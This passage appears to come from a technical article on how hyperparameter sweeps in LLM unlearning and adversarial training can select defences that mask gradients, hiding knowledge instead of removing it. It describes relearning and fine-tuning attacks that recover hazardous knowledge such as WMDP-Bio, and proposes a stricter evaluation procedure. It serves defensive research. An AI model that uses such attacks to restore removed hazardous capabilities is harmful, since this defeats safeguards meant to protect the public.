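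The sweep selects for a large gap regardless of whether tiny gradients, exploding first steps or high curvature produced it. In this example, another learning rate works, so the gradients still lead to the knowledge and shattering does not explain the gap. Real shattering would be harder to catch, because all five attacks follow the same gradients. If a coefficient of 10,000 made the gradients so erratic that the attacks stopped at 27% at every learning rate, a sweep using the best-of-five score would select that model too. An attack that uses no gradients might expose the shattering.

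The more settings a sweep tries, the more likely it is to produce a model that defeats the attack in this way. If each setting independently has a 2% chance of doing so, a sweep of five settings has about a 10% chance of producing at least one such model, and a sweep of 100 has an 87% chance. An automated search increases the risk further because it uses the scores of earlier trials to choose later settings. Once it finds a setting that disrupts the attack, it tries similar ones, much as TAR's outer loop could lower its loss by disrupting the inner attack.

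Researchers often widen a range when the best value lies at its edge, a sensible habit that can do harm here. The value that scores best under the fixed attack, 1,000, is at the edge, so a developer following this habit would try 10,000 next.

### A documented case in adversarial training

The closest real case comes from TRADES, a form of adversarial training introduced in 2019. Its loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \text{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

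where $p_\theta$ stands for the predicted class probabilities. The second term penalises any change in the predictions that an attack can cause, much like logit pairing, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes training runs in which accuracy under ten-step PGD is far higher than under AutoAttack. It identifies $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate as the main influences on this gap. A sweep scored by ten-step PGD would tend to select the runs with inflated accuracy. But among several CIFAR-100 runs that differed only in random seed, some had the problem and others did not. Limiting the range of $\beta$ can therefore make masking rarer at best, and a developer still has to check each run.

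The paper uses two measures for such checks. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) shows how much further the loss could rise within the allowed limit if the gradient at the attacked image $x'$ held everywhere:

$$\text{FOSC}(x') = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x')\|_1 - \big\langle x' - x,\; \nabla_x L(x') \big\rangle$$

Take an image with two pixels, a limit of 8 and a gradient of $(3, -1)$ at the attacked image. If the attack has changed the pixels by $(8, -8)$, the FOSC is $32 - 32 = 0$, and the attack has nothing left to gain by following the gradient. If it has instead changed them by $(-8, -8)$, the FOSC is $32 + 16 = 48$, because the first pixel is at the wrong limit. A high value suggests masking, but a low value doesn't rule it out, since a gradient of zero also gives a FOSC of zero. The other measure is the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive attack steps, which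 is low when the gradient keeps changing direction.

Some researchers choose $\beta$ using a single attack. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 at several values of $\beta$ and chose 9 because it gave the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. It then used 9 on CIFAR-100 without another sweep. Nothing indicates that the chosen network had masked gradients. At $\beta = 15$, accuracy was 48.9% under the one-step attack and 44.8% under PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger, as it should be. But the selection rule did not include a check for masking.

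### How four unlearning papers ran their sweeps

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tuned its method with an automated search. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) searched over the attacker's learning rate. The table compares them with the two November 2026 papers whose sweeps the first section introduced.

| Paper | Defence sweep | Treatment of damaged models | Attack used in scoring |
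|---|---|---|---|
| Sondej and colleagues | 300 to 800 automated trials per search | Rejects trials that do too much harm to general performance | One fixed fine-tuning attack |
| Yang and colleagues | Lowest learning rate that reaches the forgetting target | Measures accuracy on other knowledge | Three learning rates, highest recovery counts |
| *ShadowBench* | Five learning rates, up to three passes | Rejects collapsed versions | None |
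| *Forget What Comes Next* | About 2,400 settings in all | Plots the loss of ability for each setting | None |

MUDMAN resembles TAR. It trains a copy of the model to relearn the unwanted material and computes the unlearning gradient on that copy. It then changes only those weights for which this gradient has the same sign as the gradient of the retain loss. (The researchers call this step disruption masking, which has nothing to do with gradient masking.)

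Every trial in their search unlearns and then relearns, so the score measures how well the unlearning survives an attack, which is better than scoring the model before relearning. But the attack is always plain gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 in most experiments and 0.0003 in the tests on WMDP-Bio. A setting that shrinks the gradients tenfold also slows this attack tenfold. With up to six hyperparameters and 800 trials, the search had many chances to find such a setting.

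It is unclear whether it did. Sondej and colleagues also tried several ways of shrinking the gradients available for relearning, and these did worse than simpler methods, so masking was apparently not an easy way to get a good score. But changing the weights in the first layer of each feedforward block worked best. They suggest that only these weights can switch a neuron off, which stops backpropagation from updating the weights going into or out of it. If they are right, part of the measured robustness comes from blocked gradients, as in gradient sealing, and some of the knowledge may still be in the weights. They acknowledge that they tested recovery only by fine-tuning.

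They also tried LoRA as the relearning attack but dropped it because its results were unpredictable, probably because some runs started from a lucky initialisation. Dropping it made the comparison between methods less noisy but also weakened the attack, since a real attacker can retry until a run gets lucky. They handled luck on the defender's side better, by reporting the average of the last 30 valid trials of each search (60 for WMDP-Bio) instead of the single best trial. Averaging protects against one freak run, but not against a search that has settled on hyperparameters where the attack fails for the wrong reason, such as masked gradients.

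Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. They reported the highest accuracy the attack reached at any point across three learning rates. In the 30% attack on a Llama model with three billion parameters, accuracy recovered to 75.5% after RMU but only to 14.3% after their own method, SSIUU. They had chosen the three rates by attacking models unlearned with gradient ascent, with and without a retain loss. A model unlearned in another way may be most vulnerable at a different rate, so Hossain and colleagues sweep the attack again on the defended models. The forget set was also small, with about 33 questions, so SSIUU's lead over NPO in the 10% attack, 14.8% against 18.3%, amounts to roughly one question.

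A more basic weakness of a sweep without any attack is that its score can bear little relation to what the models still know, as the *ShadowBench* results illustrate. Its selection rule favours the highest perplexity on the forgotten facts, here facts about Elon Musk. For Qwen3-8B, the chosen versions had perplexities of 128 with gradient ascent, 70 with gradient ascent plus a retain term, and 2,531 with NPO. All three still solved 58% to 69% of the questions that described Musk without naming him, and they named him in their reasoning about nine times out of ten.

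*Forget What Comes Next* reports the whole trade-off for seven methods instead of picking one, because the selection rule can change which method looks best. The hyperparameter search took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors. For a test that needed a single model from each method, the paper used the model whose forgetting was closest to that of a model retrained without the forget set. This rule doesn't reward extreme forgetting, so it is less likely to select an extreme setting. However, the paper measures the trade-off before any attack, when a model that hides its knowledge can score the same as one that has lost it. Plotting the score after a strong attack would distinguish the two.

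### Why limit the defence sweep

There appears to be no published convention of limiting sweeps to avoid gradient shattering. Papers that limit their sweeps usually give other reasons. For example, *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (2024) uses default settings because an exhaustive search would make unlearning slow. The idea that limits protect against masking is an inference from the failures described so far, many of which occurred at extreme settings, such as a long step in one-step adversarial training or a huge multiplier in SpecDef.

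A limit helps most when the developer can afford only a weak attack. If the invented sweep had stopped at a coefficient of 10, the fixed attack would have picked the right setting. The same reasoning applies to other hyperparameters that control how violently a method changes the model:

- **Learning rate.** Yang and colleagues look for the lowest rate that still reaches the forgetting target, because high rates often destroy other knowledge. A low rate also makes it less likely that the weights jump to a region with unusual gradients, although nobody has tested this directly.
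- **Loss weight.** A heavily weighted penalty can be satisfied by misleading the attack, as logit pairing showed. Yang and colleagues tried four weights for their own penalty. The smallest left the model highly vulnerable, 0.001 and 0.01 both helped, and from 0.01 upwards accuracy on other questions began to fall.
- **Steering coefficient.** A larger coefficient in RMU improves the score before an attack, which is no evidence of resistance to one.
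- **Number of steps.** Extra steps keep changing the model after it has reached the target. Yang and colleagues stop at 33% accuracy on questions with three options, which is the level of guessing.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) provides the best evidence for a limit on the total change. The experiment applied the same fine-tuning attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. The attack usually reversed forgetting that happened after unlearning began to disrupt general performance, but it never restored WMDP accuracy above its level at that point. Robustness could collapse after as little as 0.1% disruption on the retain set. With a retain loss of 3, a 0.1% limit would allow an increase of only 0.003, whereas most of Sondej and colleagues' searches allowed 0.05.

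This result concerns reversible forgetting rather than masking, but it supports the same precaution, because a sweep that rewards forgetting regardless of what else is lost will go past the point beyond which forgetting doesn't last. The result calls for some caution because the threshold was chosen by trial and error as the highest value for which the pattern held, and all 50 runs were tested against the same attack.

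### Limits on the attack sweep

Limiting the attack sweep has the opposite effect. In the invented example, an evaluator who drops four of the five learning rates goes back to the score on which the worst model came first. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), the relearning attack hardly changed any configuration's WMDP-Bio accuracy when it ran at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-5}$. An evaluation at the lower rate alone would have made all of them look robust.

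The paper suggests that companies offering fine-tuning as a service could cap the learning rate as an extra defence. As long as the company also caps the number of steps, an evaluator can legitimately restrict the attack sweep to those limits, because real attackers using the service face them too. Someone who has downloaded the weights isn't bound by either cap.

Some settings should be excluded from an attack sweep. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that low learning rates recovered nothing and high ones destroyed the model, so only the middle of the range was informative. Three of five optimiser settings failed as attacks. Plain gradient descent at a rate of $10^{-4}$ recovered nothing from any method, and Adafactor, an optimiser designed to save memory, ruined every model. The paper treats a setting as uninformative about robustness if no method recovers meaningfully under it. Sondej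 and colleagues, however, used plain gradient descent at rates three to ten times higher and found that it usually undid earlier unlearning methods at once.

The type of attack matters as well. Full fine-tuning was the strongest attack in the sweeps of *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), whereas LoRA did better in the early tests of TAR. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* also derives a bound on how far an attack can move the model back towards its forgotten answers. The bound grows with the learning rate and the number of steps, so a result at one rate gives little assurance about higher ones. Comparisons across papers give even less assurance because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the papers' fine-tuning attacks differ in data, batch size, number of steps and other settings.

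### What a limited defence sweep costs

The best setting may be close to ones that fail, as it was for the attack step in one-step adversarial training. Cautiously limiting that step to eight brightness levels would have lowered robust accuracy by two points.

A limit can also favour one method over another. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) restricted a competing method to three minimisation steps and two maximisation steps so that it used about as much compute as the paper's own method. Matching compute is reasonable, but the competitor might have done better with more steps. The paper also reports that no satisfactory model could be trained with this competitor in at least one setting. Using the same range of learning rates for every method can be just as unfair. In *ShadowBench*, NPO needed a higher rate on Qwen3-8B than the other two methods did, so a cap at $10^{-5}$ would have left the model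 barely changed.

Rules for rejecting models can allow choices that readers don't see. *ShadowBench* rejects versions whose perplexity on general text exceeds about 100 or whose output has visibly broken down. For gradient ascent with a retain term on Qwen3-8B, it chose the version after two passes, which had a forget perplexity of 70. After the third pass, forget perplexity reached 4,472, but perplexity on general text was only 13.7, well under the limit. The researchers presumably rejected this version by eye, since they describe it as collapsed, and its predictions about related people had become much worse. That decision may well have been right, but it affects the paper's main finding, because the hidden knowledge of Musk disappeared in the third pass. A numerical limit on damage to related knowledge, set in advance, would have made the decision easier to check.

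### A procedure for the sweep

The following procedure limits the range and changes the score, because neither remedy is enough alone.

1. **Fix the bounds in advance.** Before seeing any results, the developer writes down the ranges, the number of trials, the rejection rules and the final score. A pilot on a different subject can supply the ranges. When comparing methods, it is fairer to give them the same permitted loss of general ability than the same numerical range, since a learning rate that is gentle for one method may be destructive for another. If the best value lies at the edge, the developer widens the range only after a stronger attack has confirmed the result.

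2. **Reject damaged runs and runs with unhealthy gradients.** General ability needs a numerical threshold. For image classifiers, FOSC and the similarity of successive gradients can reveal masking. For language models, a short trial attack can show whether the loss falls smoothly, explodes in the first few steps or hardly moves, compared with the original model under the same attack. No accepted thresholds exist for these gradient checks, so borderline runs should face stronger attacks instead of automatic rejection. Passing the checks should never earn a run a better score, or the search will start to optimise for passing them.

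3. **Score each setting by the strongest of several attacks.** These should cover a range of learning rates, full fine-tuning and LoRA, and at least one attack without gradients. The toolkit of Hossain and colleagues can automate part of this. In one example, it runs 50 trials of a LoRA attack and uses the results so far to look for more harmful settings. The evaluator should repeat the most successful attack with new random seeds, because the best of 50 noisy trials will look better than it is.

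4. **Re-test the winner with an attack that played no part in the selection.** It should differ in kind, not only in its learning rate. Yang and colleagues provide an example that needs no gradients. They read the model's preference between the right answer and a wrong one from its intermediate layers. After gradient ascent with a retain term, some layers preferred the right answer only about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from ignorance, which shows that the model still carried information about it. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

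If the winning configuration fails the re-test, the developer can move to the runner-up. But the developer has then used the re-test attack to choose between configurations, so the runner-up needs to be tested with a new attack. The developer should also report the failure.

Stronger scoring takes more compute, but a few extra attacks per trial are manageable. In the Llama searches of Sondej and colleagues, each trial had 120 steps of unlearning and 120 of relearning, and 500 trials took about seven hours on one GPU. Five relearning attacks per trial would triple the number of steps and raise the time to about 21 hours. Fifty attacks per trial would take more than a week.

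A developer can skip some of the attacks and still choose the same setting. The best of five attacks always recovers at least as much as any one of them, so a setting's score under the quick attack is a minimum for its score under all five. That is enough to rule some settings out, but not to choose the best one. In the invented sweep, the developer would run all five attacks on the settings with the lowest quick-attack scores first, and find scores of 61% for a coefficient of 1,000, 57% for 100 and 52% for 10. The coefficient of 1 already scores 58% under the quick attack, so it can't beat 52% and needs no further testing.
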